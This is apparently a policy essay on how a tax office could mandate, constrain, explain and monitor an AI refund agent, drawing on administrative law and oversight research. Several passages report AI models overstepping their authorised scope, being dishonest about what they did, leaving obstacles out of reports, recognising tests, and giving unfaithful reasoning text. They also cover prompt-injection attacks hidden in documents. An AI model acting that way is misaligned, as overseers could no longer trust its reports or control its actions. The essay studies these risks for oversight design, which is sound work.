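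The paper does not set a value for α, but comparing costs can suggest one. Let L be the cost of a wrong decision, c the cost of having an official review the case, and p the agent's confidence. If officials were always right, the agent should act when its expected cost of error, (1 − p)L, is lower than c, which means when p is higher than 1 − c/L. If a review costs €15 and a mistake costs €150, the threshold is 90%. If the mistake costs €1,500, it is 99%.

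At a 90% confidence threshold, however, an agent that was only just confident enough in each of its 5,500 daily decisions would get about 550 of them wrong. That error rate might be acceptable on financial grounds, but the minister would have trouble defending it to the people affected. The threshold is a political choice, so it belongs in the published rules and not in a configuration file.

The number p is a bigger problem. Armesto and Kolb accept that such estimates may be badly calibrated or gamed. The office can test the estimates on old claims. Officials should have agreed with the agent on about 95 of every 100 claims to which it gives 95% confidence. If they agreed on only 80, the office should rely on conditions that other systems can check outright and send the remaining claims to people.

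Armesto and Kolb also show that checking each action separately is not enough. Their example is an employee who may draft payments and approve them, but may not do both for the same payment. In the refund office, an agent might have permission to update a claimant's bank details and permission to pay refunds. With both, it could send a stranger's refund to anyone who wrote a convincing email. The envelope therefore also needs a condition on the whole sequence of steps.

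The paper's most useful test for a government is the one for stability. An office can reword a mandate without changing its meaning and then see whether the set of permitted actions changes. The Director could have two lawyers write instructions for the same section of the Act and run the agent on 10,000 old claims with each version. If 300 results differ, those results depend on the wording of an internal document rather than on the Act.

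The paper contains no data, and both authors are executives at Taller Technologies, a software company that builds related systems. They point out that "authorized" means only that an action complies with a policy. An agent enforcing an unlawful rule, as Robodebt did, would therefore be authorized every time it acted.

### Tiers of action and a ladder of authority

Arora and colleagues sort an agent's actions into three tiers, and a lawyer could probably read this policy more easily than a set of conditions. The agent may take autonomous actions without review. It may propose advisory actions, but a person must approve them. It may never take prohibited actions, whatever instructions it receives. In their example, an agent that coordinates hospital discharges may read a patient's chart and compare medication lists. It drafts the discharge instructions for a clinician, but it may not sign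 a discharge order or change a standing medication order.

Their policy also requires stop conditions, such as a maximum number of attempts or a deadline. The hospital agent must give up when chart data has been missing for two hours. Developers often forget to set stop conditions, and Arora and colleagues call the omission a common source of runaway behaviour. They developed the scheme with two experienced practitioners and have not yet tested it on a real system.

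Some actions are hard to assign to a single tier because they are harmless in one case and serious in another. Paying a refund would belong in the autonomous tier at €400 and in the advisory tier at €4,000, so each tier still needs conditions like those in the envelope.

Before any of this, Arora and colleagues would require the office to justify using an agent by specifying in advance a measurable advantage it must have over simpler software. Their hospital agent has to cut delays and medication errors by at least 20% over 90 patient episodes. The refund agent would pass this test for some claims but not others. If a taxpayer has paid the same bill twice, an ordinary program can subtract one number from another and send the money back, so the agent is worth its risks only for claims where somebody has to make sense of receipts and letters.

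Gleb Tsipursky, a consultant who helps organisations adopt AI, proposes an "authority ladder" for United States agencies in a FedScoop opinion piece, *Federal AI needs an authority ladder before agents get the keys*. The ladder ranks whole systems. Advisory AI reads and proposes. Bounded agents take reversible actions in a confined setting, with short-lived credentials and full logs. Consequential agents can take actions such as altering important records or making decisions with legal or financial effects. Under the proposal, an agency should not use one without an independent evaluation, continuous monitoring and a tested plan for incidents.

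The refund agent would belong on the top rung even if it only paid refunds of €40, because its refusals have legal effects. That seems right, though the ladder would put an agent that ran the army's payroll on the same rung. Tsipursky's more practical proposal is that every system have an authority statement listing its credentials, the data and networks it can reach, its ability to run code and contact outsiders, and what it may do without approval. Officials would have to approve any increase in that authority. The tax office could publish most of the statement, and members of parliament could compare it with the Act.

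### How well agents keep to their instructions

A mandate can rely on written instructions to enforce a limit only if agents reliably follow them. An early test, τ-bench (2024), gave agents the written policies of an airline and a shop and had them serve simulated customers. The best agents completed fewer than half of the tasks. In the shop, they succeeded in all eight attempts at the same task less than a quarter of the time. Models have improved a lot since, but repeated attempts are still a useful test for a tax office, which should give the same claim the same answer every time.

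The best recent figures come from a developer's tests of its own product. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model, released in September, stays within its authorised scope better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding-agent tasks, it received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour. It resisted users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions 99.99% of the time. It resisted attacks from outside material, such as a document the agent had to read, 99.79% of the time, up from 96.23% for the older model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) adds that in realistic workplace tests the model was significantly less likely to make unauthorised transactions or take excessive access.

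Refund claims consist largely of documents written by strangers. If one claim in a hundred contained an attack as good as OpenAI's, the refund agent would receive 55 such attacks a day. About one would succeed every nine days at the newer rate, compared with about two a day at the older rate. Even at the newer rate, the office would need something other than the agent to stop a bad payment. OpenAI warns that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability in every setting.

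An outside test was less favourable. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier models to carry out unauthorised cyberattacks in a simulation, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. OpenAI's findings and the institute's can both be true, since a model may stay within its limits more often on ordinary work and less often on a particular kind of task. A tax office should therefore test the agent on tax claims rather than rely on a general score.

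OpenAI then shelved the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* dates the news to 28 September. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, explained the decision in a Wall Street Journal interview, republished as Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*. The model had become less honest about what it had and had not done. It had also become worse at what OpenAI calls scope authorization, because it would push ahead without asking the user's permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when that might be unsafe.

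Jain described a tradeoff between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", a tendency to give up when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra had improved on laziness. Under the rule on gaps, the tax office's mandate requires a model to stop at a missing receipt, but a developer with other customers in mind might count that behaviour as a fault and train it away.

Later models look better, though not in every respect. *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that OpenAI told customers GPT-6.1 Terra is more likely than its predecessor to stay within scope and to admit what it could not do. Terra is a cheaper model that OpenAI recommends for work such as entering invoices into accounting software. On prompts that OpenAI collected because they lead models to make errors, Terra made errors 4.3% of the time at its highest effort setting and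 16.7% at a low one. A mandate that names a model should therefore also specify its effort setting, because somebody may otherwise lower it to save money.

GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). Its system card, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports results similar to GPT-6 Astra's on most alignment tests. But the new model was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports, and it showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested. thezvi expects such tests to become more misleading over time. OpenAI does at least look for these faults separately, and the contents list of its *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) has headings for obeying restrictions, respecting warnings and "blocker deception". A tax office could reasonably ask any vendor for results under the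 same headings.

This evidence comes mostly from one company, and much of it concerns coding and computer security. Still, it supports using instructions to guide the agent's judgment, since a good model follows them nearly all the time, and using permissions to enforce any limit whose breach would do serious harm. The agent's own account of its work should not count as proof that it kept to either.

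### The refund agent's limits

The table puts the refund agent's limits together and shows what enforces each one.

| Subject | Limit | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Amount per claim | Up to €750, in full; an official decides anything higher | Payment system |
| Amount per day | €3 million in total, until the Director releases more | Payment system |
| Persons affected | Only claims whose result changes nobody else's tax | Claims database, as far as it records the link |
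| Data it may read | The open claim, that claimant's return and wage record, and the registers that show who qualifies | Database permissions |
| Acts it may never take | Changing bank details, imposing penalties, deciding objections, reopening paid claims, editing its own instructions or logs | The agent's account lacks these functions |
| Cases it must escalate | Gaps in the rules, conflicting rules, doubtful evidence, documents with text aimed at the software | Instructions, with officials checking a sample |

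The daily total guards against a failure that the limit per claim would miss. If the agent paid the maximum on every claim, 5,500 payments of €750 would cost €4.1 million in a day, but the daily total would stop it after 4,000 payments. The office has to set the total well above an ordinary day's refunds, or honest claimants will have to wait on busy days.

The limit on persons deals with cases such as divorced parents who both claim for the same child. Paying one parent means refusing the other, who may not know the question has come up, so an official should see both files together.

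The Dutch tax office's use of nationality shows why the agent should not be able to read everything the office holds. Removing the nationality field is easy, but the agent could still guess nationality from the names on receipts and letters. The payment system can match the name on a bank account without showing it to the agent, which removes one source of names. The office can test whether the remaining names affect the agent's decisions by changing them on old claims and running the claims again.

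The last row is the weakest because it depends on the agent noticing that something is wrong. Armesto and Kolb propose two measures that would help, escalation recall and escalation precision. Recall is the share of cases needing an official that reached one, and the office can estimate it only by checking claims the agent did not escalate. Precision is the share of escalated cases in which the official changed the result or confirmed that the case needed approval. An agent that escalated every case would have perfect recall, but the office would again need several hundred clerks to handle them.

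Each row should also cite the section of the Act or the published rule it comes from. When parliament changes the time limit for claims, the Director's staff can then find every instruction and database setting that depends on it and change them all on the same day.

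## Reasons, notice and a hearing

The Director's staff can trace each limit on the refund agent back to a section of the Act, but a claimant sees only the letter refusing her €400 refund. Her options depend on what the office must tell her and whom she can reach. Lawyers usually defend duties to give notice, hear people and state reasons as protections for the individual. These duties also help legislators control officials who know more than they do.

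### Procedure as a means of control

McCubbins, Noll and Weingast's *Structure and Process, Politics and Policy* (1989) develops an argument they first made in 1987. Legislators who lack an agency's expertise cannot easily tell whether its decisions are right, and watching it closely takes time. But they can specify whom the agency must notify and hear, what it must prove and what record it must keep. The article explains why they would want to set these requirements beforehand rather than correct the agency afterwards.

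In a simplified version of its example, three coalition parties must all agree before parliament can change the law. One wants the office to pay 2% interest on late refunds, another 4% and the third 6%. They settle on 4%, but the statute promises only a "fair" rate. If the office then pays 3%, the party that wanted 2% prefers that to 4% and blocks any increase. If the office pays 1%, all three want a higher rate, but the 2% party will accept nothing above 3%, because 3% is as far from 2% as 1% is. Either way, parliament cannot get back to 4%, although no party has changed its mind and everybody knows what the office did.

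Procedure reduces this risk partly by deciding whose information counts. When the article appeared, American companies had to prove a drug safe before they could sell it, whereas a chemical stayed on the market unless someone proved it dangerous. The rule for chemicals gave their makers an advantage over environmentalists before any official looked at the evidence. Procedure also prevents surprises, because an agency that must announce a proposal, invite comments and justify the result on a public record gives politicians time to object while the old policy is still in force.

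McCubbins and colleagues expect legislators to "stack the deck" in favour of the groups a law is meant to help. They also expect procedure to keep an agency's decisions in line with what those groups want as those wishes change, without a new statute.

The refund agent makes delay more valuable, because a change to its instructions takes effect overnight, whereas retraining the clerks gave some warning of a new policy. A duty to publish changes in advance restores that warning. The duty should not apply when the Director is repairing a fault, since claimants would otherwise wait a month for a correction they need at once.

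Legislators could instead try to build their wishes into the software. Cuéllar and Huq (2022), in *Artificially Intelligent Regulation*, suggest that a statute which includes a learning algorithm would leave officials less discretion later. They concede that legislators would then have to trust the people who write the code, and that a majority long out of power might continue to control policy through the software.

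### Who uses the procedures

The main objection is that procedures help people who are already organised. Murphy (2012) argues that companies will generally use procedural rights to put more pressure on agencies than public interest groups do. When a rule threatens a few firms' profits, they give it their full attention and pay for lawyers, scientists and lobbyists.

The evidence on American rulemaking mostly supports this. Jason and Susan Yackee studied more than 30 rules and almost 1,700 public comments from 1994 to 2001. Only comments from business influenced the final rules, and business had more influence when it supplied a larger share of the comments.

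In McCubbins and colleagues' theory, procedures are supposed to favour the groups the legislature had in mind, but this does not always happen. When the agency that ran Medicare, the American health programme for older people, rewrote its payments to doctors, it responded more to doctors who expected cuts than to those the new system was meant to benefit. Procedures seem to give influence to whoever has the resources to use them, and legislators can only partly predict who that will be.

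In a tax office, the organised party might be a firm that files 20,000 claims a year for its clients. It knows the deadlines and has a standard letter of objection. A nurse with one claim doesn't know the deadlines and has no such letter. If objecting requires a form and three documents, the firm will object and most nurses will not, so officials will correct the agent's mistakes about the firm's clients and rarely hear of its mistakes about nurses.

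McCubbins and colleagues argue that agencies depend less on well organised groups when they have money to gather their own information and to help badly organised groups take part. For the tax office, this remedy means sending reasons without waiting for a request, making an objection as easy as answering a letter, and having officials review some refusals that nobody contested.

### Administrative law for AI delegates

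In *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, legal scholar Nicholas Caputo (2025) applies these ideas to AI systems and asks whether people who write rules for AI may leave part of that work to AI. He compares these people to Congress and the courts, which oversee agencies that know more than they do and may drift from their purpose. He concludes from administrative law that delegation should have a specific and limited aim, and that people might keep some matters for themselves, such as the thresholds for critical risks. An AI delegate should give reasons and follow a set process, because overseers can check both even when they cannot judge the answer. It should also have to consider public comments.

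Caputo calls the analysis preliminary and accepts that administrative law does not fit every problem. The comparison looks weakest for the duty to give reasons. That duty disciplines an agency partly because good reasons take work to produce. Officials who expect to defend a rule in court collect evidence, and sometimes the evidence persuades them to drop the rule. A language model can produce a respectable justification for either answer in seconds, so asking for one achieves little unless somebody checks it.

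In *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement*, Caputo (2026) distinguishes two kinds of scrutability, his term for how easily outsiders can understand what government does. Scrutability of decisions lets people follow the evidence, assumptions and reasons behind an action, and scrutability of responsibility lets them identify who answers for it. Neither amounts to accountability, but he thinks accountability needs both, because people cannot contest or punish an action they cannot understand or trace to anyone.

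On this account, procedure has itself become hard to follow. The United States took three years to change one number in its standard for fine particles in the air. The Environmental Protection Agency received 700,000 comments and published a preamble of about 200 pages, although the law asks for a concise statement. Caputo reads the Supreme Court's recent cases as attempts to restore clarity. In June 2026, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, the Court struck down the job protection of the commissioners who run the Federal Trade Commission, so that voters can hold the president responsible for them. The ruling may make it clearer whom to blame for an agency's decisions, but it does not help people understand those decisions.

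The refund agent has the same imbalance. The mandate names the Director, so it is clear who is responsible, but she too may not understand how the agent reached a particular refusal.

Caputo would require a "Model and System Dossier" for each AI system that an agency relies on. The dossier would record the system's purpose and data, its test results for different groups of people, its known weaknesses, every change to it, and the officials in charge. If the agency had passed an independent audit, courts would presume that the technical side of its decisions was reasonable, and a challenger would have to show a specific flaw.

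A dossier of this kind would be useful to an auditor or a parliamentary committee but not to the nurse. Even if it showed that 99.5% of the agent's refusals were correct, the office would still have wronged her. Caputo also wants an AI system to write each person an individual explanation of a refusal, including what evidence would help on appeal. If true, the explanation would be a great improvement on a form letter that cites a section number, but he admits that it may not be true. A model's reasons exist, if anywhere, in patterns of activity inside the network that nobody can yet interpret, and a written explanation may be made up afterwards.

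### The reason given at the time

American law has a rule against justifying a decision with reasons made up afterwards, which comes from the Supreme Court's *Securities Comm'n v. Chenery Corp* (1943). Managers of a utility holding company had bought its preferred shares while it was reorganising. The Securities and Exchange Commission refused to treat those shares like everybody else's, citing principles of fairness that it believed courts had already established. The Court found that those principles did not support the order. The commission might have justified the order on other grounds, but the Court would judge it only on those the commission had relied on.

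The case returned to the Supreme Court four years later. The commission had reconsidered, written new reasons and reached the same result, and this time the Court upheld it. The Court added that an agency must state its grounds clearly enough that judges do not have to guess at them.

Courts are less strict with other institutions. Stack (2007), in *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery*, notes that the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes on grounds Congress never gave, and that an appeal court may affirm a correct judgment that rests on bad reasoning. He connects the stricter rule for agencies to delegation: an agency uses power the legislature gave it, so it must show that it exercised the judgment the legislature asked for. The same argument applies with more force to a machine that uses an official's power.

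Caputo describes the rule as a duty to give true reasons, but in practice courts enforce something narrower. They look at the ground the agency gave when it acted, and since *United States v. Morgan* (1941) they have generally refused to question officials about their thinking. They make an exception when there is strong evidence of bad faith, as in 2019, when the Supreme Court found that the Commerce Department had contrived its reason for adding a citizenship question to the census.

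The refund agent can easily satisfy the narrower rule by logging a ground before the office sends the letter. The office must then defend the refusal on that ground alone. This gives claimants little protection, because if one shows that the ground was wrong, the agent can decide again within seconds on another ground that may be just as bad. The *Chenery* rule works because it makes an agency think the case through again, so an official should make the second decision when the agent's ground fails.

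### Whether reasoning text gives the reason

Many current models write out their working before they answer, in what researchers call a chain of thought. Several experiments suggest that this text does not reliably record how the model reached its answer. If so, the office cannot rely on it for its own records or for a summary to the claimant.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a note suggesting that a particular answer was correct. When a model switched to the hinted answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's about 39%. In the other cases, the models gave ordinary-looking arguments for an answer they had apparently taken from the hint. A refund agent might likewise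 rely on a confident note from a tax adviser attached to the receipts, and not mention the note in its reasons.

In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), Iván Arcuschin and colleagues looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting hints. They asked models whether one thing was larger or came earlier than another, then asked again with the two swapped. Some models sometimes answered yes to both questions and argued plausibly for each answer. The rate was about 13% for GPT-4o mini but close to zero for the best reasoning models they tried.

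METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, got more encouraging results in 2025 when it repeated the hint experiments with hints too complicated to use without working through them. The reasoning text then almost always revealed the hints. The text is apparently most reliable when the model cannot reach its answer without writing out the steps, but a claim for a pair of work shoes may be simple enough to decide without doing so.

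Newer models may not make this easier. OpenAI stated in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning had become harder to monitor. Monitoring here means searching the reasoning text for signs of misconduct, which is easier than establishing the real reason for a decision about one taxpayer. OpenAI has also tended to give customers a summary of the reasoning rather than the original, so a tax office might never have the text it would need to file.

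Officials also give reasons that are not the real ones. A clerk who dislikes a claimant's name can refuse the claim and cite a missing receipt without being found out. A biased agent would affect far more people, but the office can expose the bias by rerunning old claims with the names changed, which it cannot do with a clerk.

That suggests a better check than reading the model's account of itself. Caputo proposes comparing an explanation with the evidence it cites and with the system's behaviour in similar cases. Suppose the office refuses a claim because the register shows that the claimant had no job that year. Staff can change that entry on a copy of the file and run the agent on it again. If the agent still refuses, the stated ground was not the whole reason. There may be a harmless explanation, such as a second sufficient ground, but then the letter should have included it.

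The limits in the refund agent's mandate make this check manageable. Every refusal must be based on a tax register, so another system can confirm the reason before the letter goes out. Anyone with access can also verify it, regardless of how the model reached its decision.

This leaves a gap when the agent treats equally unqualified people differently. It might refuse one because of the register entry and pass the other to an official, who looks at her papers and finds a way to pay. The letter to the first claimant would be accurate and would satisfy the *Chenery* rule, but nobody would have explained the difference in treatment. Only a comparison across many claims could reveal it.

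### Arkansas, France and Italy

Courts dealt with unexplained automated decisions before governments used language models. In 2016 the Arkansas Department of Human Services began using an algorithm, instead of nurses' judgment, to decide how many hours of home care disabled and elderly people should get. An assessor filled in a long questionnaire, and the algorithm sorted each person into a group with a fixed number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. The nurses who did the assessments could not tell people why.

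A federal judge found in 2016 that the department's notices did not adequately explain the cuts. In a separate case, *Arkansas Department of Human Services v. Ledgerwood* (2017), the state's Supreme Court upheld an order barring the department from using the system, because the department had probably failed to give the public proper notice of the change. The lawsuits also uncovered mistakes in the software, including in how it handled cerebral palsy and diabetes.

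The algorithm followed fixed rules, so someone with the documents and enough patience could have explained every result. The people affected got no explanation because nobody at the department had the job of providing one. The errors came out only after a lawyer could question the people behind the system, which is good evidence that giving claimants reasons improves accuracy as well as being courteous.

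When France's Constitutional Council reviewed a data protection law in June 2018 (decision 2018-765 DC), it set conditions in advance for individual decisions based solely on an algorithm. The authority must tell the person that it decided this way, explain the algorithm's main features on request and avoid sensitive data. If secrecy prevents that explanation, the authority may not decide by algorithm alone. Anyone affected can appeal, and the authority may not decide the appeal by algorithm alone.

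The Council also held that the authority must understand and control the system well enough to explain to a person, in detail and in terms she can understand, how it was applied to her. It concluded that an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval cannot be the sole basis for such a decision.

The refund agent might comply with the ban on self-revision, since a model normally stays the same between updates. The duty to explain is harder to meet. The office could explain a refusal based on a register entry, but it could not explain in detail how the model decided that an illness was a "reasonable cause" for a late claim. This is another reason to have officials decide what counts as a reasonable cause.

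In judgment 2270 of April 2019, Italy's Council of State, its highest administrative court, ruled on software that the education ministry had used to assign teachers to schools. Some teachers had been sent far from home to posts they had not requested, and could not find out why. The court welcomed automation in principle but held that people must be able to know the rule behind it, including who wrote it, what data it uses and which factors take priority. The administration must translate the formula into the legal rule it stands for, and judges must be able to review it fully. The court also thought that software should have no discretion, so its designers must settle every possible case beforehand, however unlikely.

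The court relaxed that last point in December, when it accepted in Judgment 8472 and two related rulings that authorities could also use algorithms for discretionary decisions. It required instead that people know when a decision about them is automated and get meaningful information about its logic, that a human can confirm or reject the result, and that the system does not discriminate. The court held that software companies' interest in confidentiality could not override these requirements.

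No language model could satisfy the April judgment, because nobody can settle every case for it in advance. The sample law comes close to satisfying it by sending an official any claim that the published rules do not settle. The December rulings are easier to satisfy, perhaps too easy, because an official with no time to read the results might still count as the human who can reject them.

### The reasons field

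For the refund agent, this part of the mandate might read:

> For every claim, the office records what the agent received, the steps it took, the versions of the model and instructions it used, the ground of the decision and the evidence for that ground. The office fixes the ground before it sends the decision and may not defend a refusal on any other. Every refusal letter names the Director, says that an AI agent decided the claim, and states the ground, the rule, the fact in the claimant's file and the evidence that would change the result. The claimant may object within three months by answering the letter or by telephone, and need not argue her case in writing. An official who has not seen the agent's opinion hears her if she wishes, decides the claim afresh within 30 days and can order payment. An official who also refuses the claim signs the refusal letter. Each month, staff rerun a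 sample of refusals with the stated fact changed. If the agent still refuses a claim after the only ground for refusal has been removed, an official decides again every claim refused on that ground since the last sample without this error. The Director publishes any change to the agent's instructions 30 days before it takes effect, unless the change repairs a fault.

The claimant's telephone call has to reach someone with the power to pay her. A busy office will be tempted to offer only a call centre that reads the letter back to her, which would technically count as human contact.

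Hearings on demand take few staff if the agent refuses few claims. If it refuses 3 claims in 100, it refuses 165 a day. Even if every one of those claimants objected and each case took an hour, two dozen officials working seven-hour days could handle them, compared with the several hundred clerks the office used to need. Probably far fewer claimants would object. A benefits agency that refuses a third of its applicants would spend much more on hearings, and it should work out the cost before it buys the agent.

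Telling people what evidence would change the result also helps anyone who intends to forge it. The risk is small while refusals depend on registers that claimants cannot edit. If parliament later lets the agent refuse claims because the receipts look doubtful, the office will want to say less about what made them look doubtful, and an official should probably make those refusals instead of the agent.

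The office should keep any reasoning text the vendor supplies, because it may help an investigator find a fault, but it should not put that text in the letter as the reason for a refusal.

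## Monitoring and complaints

A principal can learn of a delegate's mistakes by waiting for objections or by inspecting the delegate's work, and the mandate must specify how the tax office will do both. A claimant who successfully objects to a wrongful refusal gets her €400. If the office looks into why she was refused, it may also learn for the first time that the refund agent is misreading the same register entry for thousands of other people.

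### Police patrols and fire alarms

*Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) describes two ways for Congress to oversee an agency, police patrols and fire alarms. In a police patrol, Congress examines a selection of the agency's activities on its own initiative, by reading documents, commissioning studies, visiting sites or holding hearings. In a fire alarm system, Congress gives citizens and interest groups the means to watch the agency, such as access to information and the right to sue, and steps in when somebody complains.

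McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress used few patrols because its members sensibly preferred alarms, not because they neglected oversight, as many scholars had concluded. Patrols mostly examine decisions that bother nobody, while a member who deals with a complaint helps a voter who will remember it. The people complaining also do much of the work. Magazinnik (2020), in *Introduction to the American Political Process*, also presents Rachel Potter's objection that agencies, too, shape procedures to suit themselves. A tax office does this when it decides how many forms a taxpayer must file to object.

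Whether patrols or alarms take less of officials' time depends on how common mistakes are. Suppose an official needs 10 minutes to check a file. If one decision in 20 is wrong, an official on patrol finds an error about every three hours, but if one in 1,000 is wrong, finding one takes about 167 hours. Suppose also that an official needs an hour to review an objection and that one objection in ten is justified. Officials relying on alarms then find an error every ten hours, so alarms take less time when the delegate seldom errs.

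But complaints only expose harms that somebody notices and resents. A claimant who receives €300 too much will probably not report it, and one who is ill or has never heard of the refund will not object either. *Fire-Alarm Signals and the Political Oversight of Regulatory Agencies* (Hopenhayn and Lohmann, 1996) shows that lopsided information from outside an agency produces lopsided political control. An office that adjusted its agent only after complaints would make it steadily more generous. Complaints also don't reveal the error rate, since 500 objections a month could mean a bad agent or a clear letter explaining how to object.

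### Inspecting two million decisions

Reading all 2 million of the refund agent's cases at 10 minutes each would take about 333,000 hours. That would require about 208 full-time reviewers, each working 1,600 hours a year, so the office would still need a large part of the staff it hoped to do without.

A random sample is far cheaper. If a share p of all decisions is wrong and reviewers read n of them, the chance that they see no error is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the office needs a sample large enough that

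(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Share of decisions wrong | Wrong decisions a year | Sample needed | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20,000 | 299 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,000 | 2,995 | 500 hours |
| 0.01% | 200 | about 30,000 | 5,000 hours |

The required sample is roughly 3 divided by the error rate and hardly depends on how many claims the office handles, so a small country's tax office would need to read almost as many files as a large one's.

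An office that reads 299 claims and finds no errors can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, but that could still mean nearly 20,000 wrong decisions a year. Measuring a rate of about 1% to within 0.2 percentage points requires reviewing about 9,500 claims, a full year's work for one reviewer.

A sample also gives every error the same weight. Suppose the agent refuses 20 claimants a year because it confuses them with dead people of the same name. A sample of 2,995 claims has about a 3% chance of including any of the 20, and the office would have to read about 280,000 claims to be 95% sure of finding one. The office would do better to select such cases by their consequences and have an official read every refusal that gives the claimant's death as the reason.

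Errors that affect a small group are just as hard to find. Suppose 4,000 claimants a year have worked abroad, and the agent wrongly refuses half of them. Those 2,000 errors are 0.1% of all decisions. A random sample of 299 claims has a 55% chance of including nobody from the group and only a 26% chance of including one of the errors. If reviewers instead drew five claims from that group, they would have a 97% chance of finding an error.

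The office has to suspect a problem with a group's claims before it can check that group more closely, and complaints can point to such problems. Three objections in a month from people with foreign payslips prove very little, but they are a good reason to read five more files from that group. The office should also sample claims every day, because errors with a shared cause tend to occur close together in time.

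*Beyond accuracy* (2026) points out that reviewers of AI in public services can only judge the cases that reach them. The agent may not escalate a claim if it is confident in a wrong decision, so the sample that reviewers check has to come mainly from claims the agent settled alone.

### Whether reviewers catch the mistakes

The arithmetic holds only if a reviewer recognises a wrong decision when she reads one. Recent experiments give reason to doubt that she will, at least when she sees the machine's answer first.

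In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025), 44 doctors in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT-4o. All had taken a course on judging AI output critically. Half received sound advice throughout, and the rest received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 84.9% and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The study is small, but its participants were better prepared than most officials would be.

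*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul et al., 2025) reports a larger experiment in which 1,400 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany made lending or hiring decisions. Some received recommendations from an AI that discriminated and others from an AI built to be fair. The professionals followed both equally often, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

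In *Bias in the Loop* (Jacob Beck and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's suggestions in a data-labelling task. Participants who distrusted AI caught more errors. When participants had to correct the errors they reported, they accepted more of the wrong suggestions, presumably because reporting an error meant extra work. A tax office that makes a reviewer redo every decision she rejects therefore gives her a reason to approve wrong ones, so someone else should do the correcting.

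Reviewers outside the laboratory also miss errors. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that one in twenty papers accepted at two computer science conferences in 2025 contained at least two references that AI had probably invented. Expert reviewers had approved all of these papers, though reviewers seldom look up every reference. *Flow-by-Flow* argues that review becomes a formality when there is persistently more material than reviewers can read.

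None of this evidence comes from a tax office. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes research on oversight as mostly artificial tasks or theory without data. Officials may oversee agents better than volunteers in experiments do because they know their own rules well, or worse because they have to read hundreds of files a week.

Older work complicates the idea that people trust machines too much. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, 2023) reports three experiments in the Netherlands, with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants. People were no more likely to follow the same advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a human expert. In the second experiment, they followed advice more readily when it matched an ethnic stereotype, whichever source it came from. That pattern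 did not appear in the third experiment, which tested civil servants shortly after the childcare benefits affair. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Ben Green, 2022) examined 41 such policies. Green argued that people mostly could not do what the policies asked of them, and that the promise of oversight made it easier for governments to adopt faulty systems and blame the people operating them. He wanted agencies to show evidence in advance that the proposed oversight works. The experiments since then support him on this point.

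The tax office can collect such evidence cheaply. Reviewers of sampled claims, like officials who receive escalated ones, should see the claimant's documents before they see the agent's decision. The office can also add files with known mistakes to the reviewers' work, as airports project images of weapons into luggage scans to test screeners. If reviewers catch only half the planted mistakes, the sample needed at an error rate of 1% rises from 299 claims to 598.

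### Robodebt

Patrols and reviewers find mistakes that the office wants to find. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, people complained and independent judges agreed with them, but the department carried on.

The Department of Human Services developed the Robodebt scheme, and the minister for social services put it forward as a budget measure in 2015, according to the record of the Royal Commission into the scheme. It was meant to recover supposed overpayments of benefits going back to 2010–11. Benefits depended on what a person earned each fortnight, but the tax office supplied only annual income, so the scheme divided that figure by 26.

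A student might work for half the year, earn A$26,000 and then claim benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight of the year, so the system counts A$13,000 as undeclared earnings and sends her a debt. The calculation is right only for people who earn the same amount all year, and people with steady jobs rarely need benefits.

Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, a welfare recipient could dispute a debt by finding payslips that might be five years old. If she didn't, the government relied on her averaged income. According to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*, some people could not answer the letters because of disability, disadvantage or distress, and the government passed some of the debts to private collectors.

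Officials knew early that the scheme might be unlawful. LSJ's *Crude, cruel and unlawful* recounts that the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned the other department throughout January and February 2015 that the law would have to change. On 20 February the minister, Scott Morrison, signed a document that mentioned a possible need for legislation. The Royal Commission found that the proposal later put to Cabinet was misleading, and Parliament never changed the law.

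The first warnings came in 2016, when people who had received debts began to win at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 a tribunal member, the law professor Terry Carney, gave the first of five rulings explaining why the debts were unlawful. In the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Bill Shorten, a minister in the government that later set up the inquiry, said there were at least 424 such cases.

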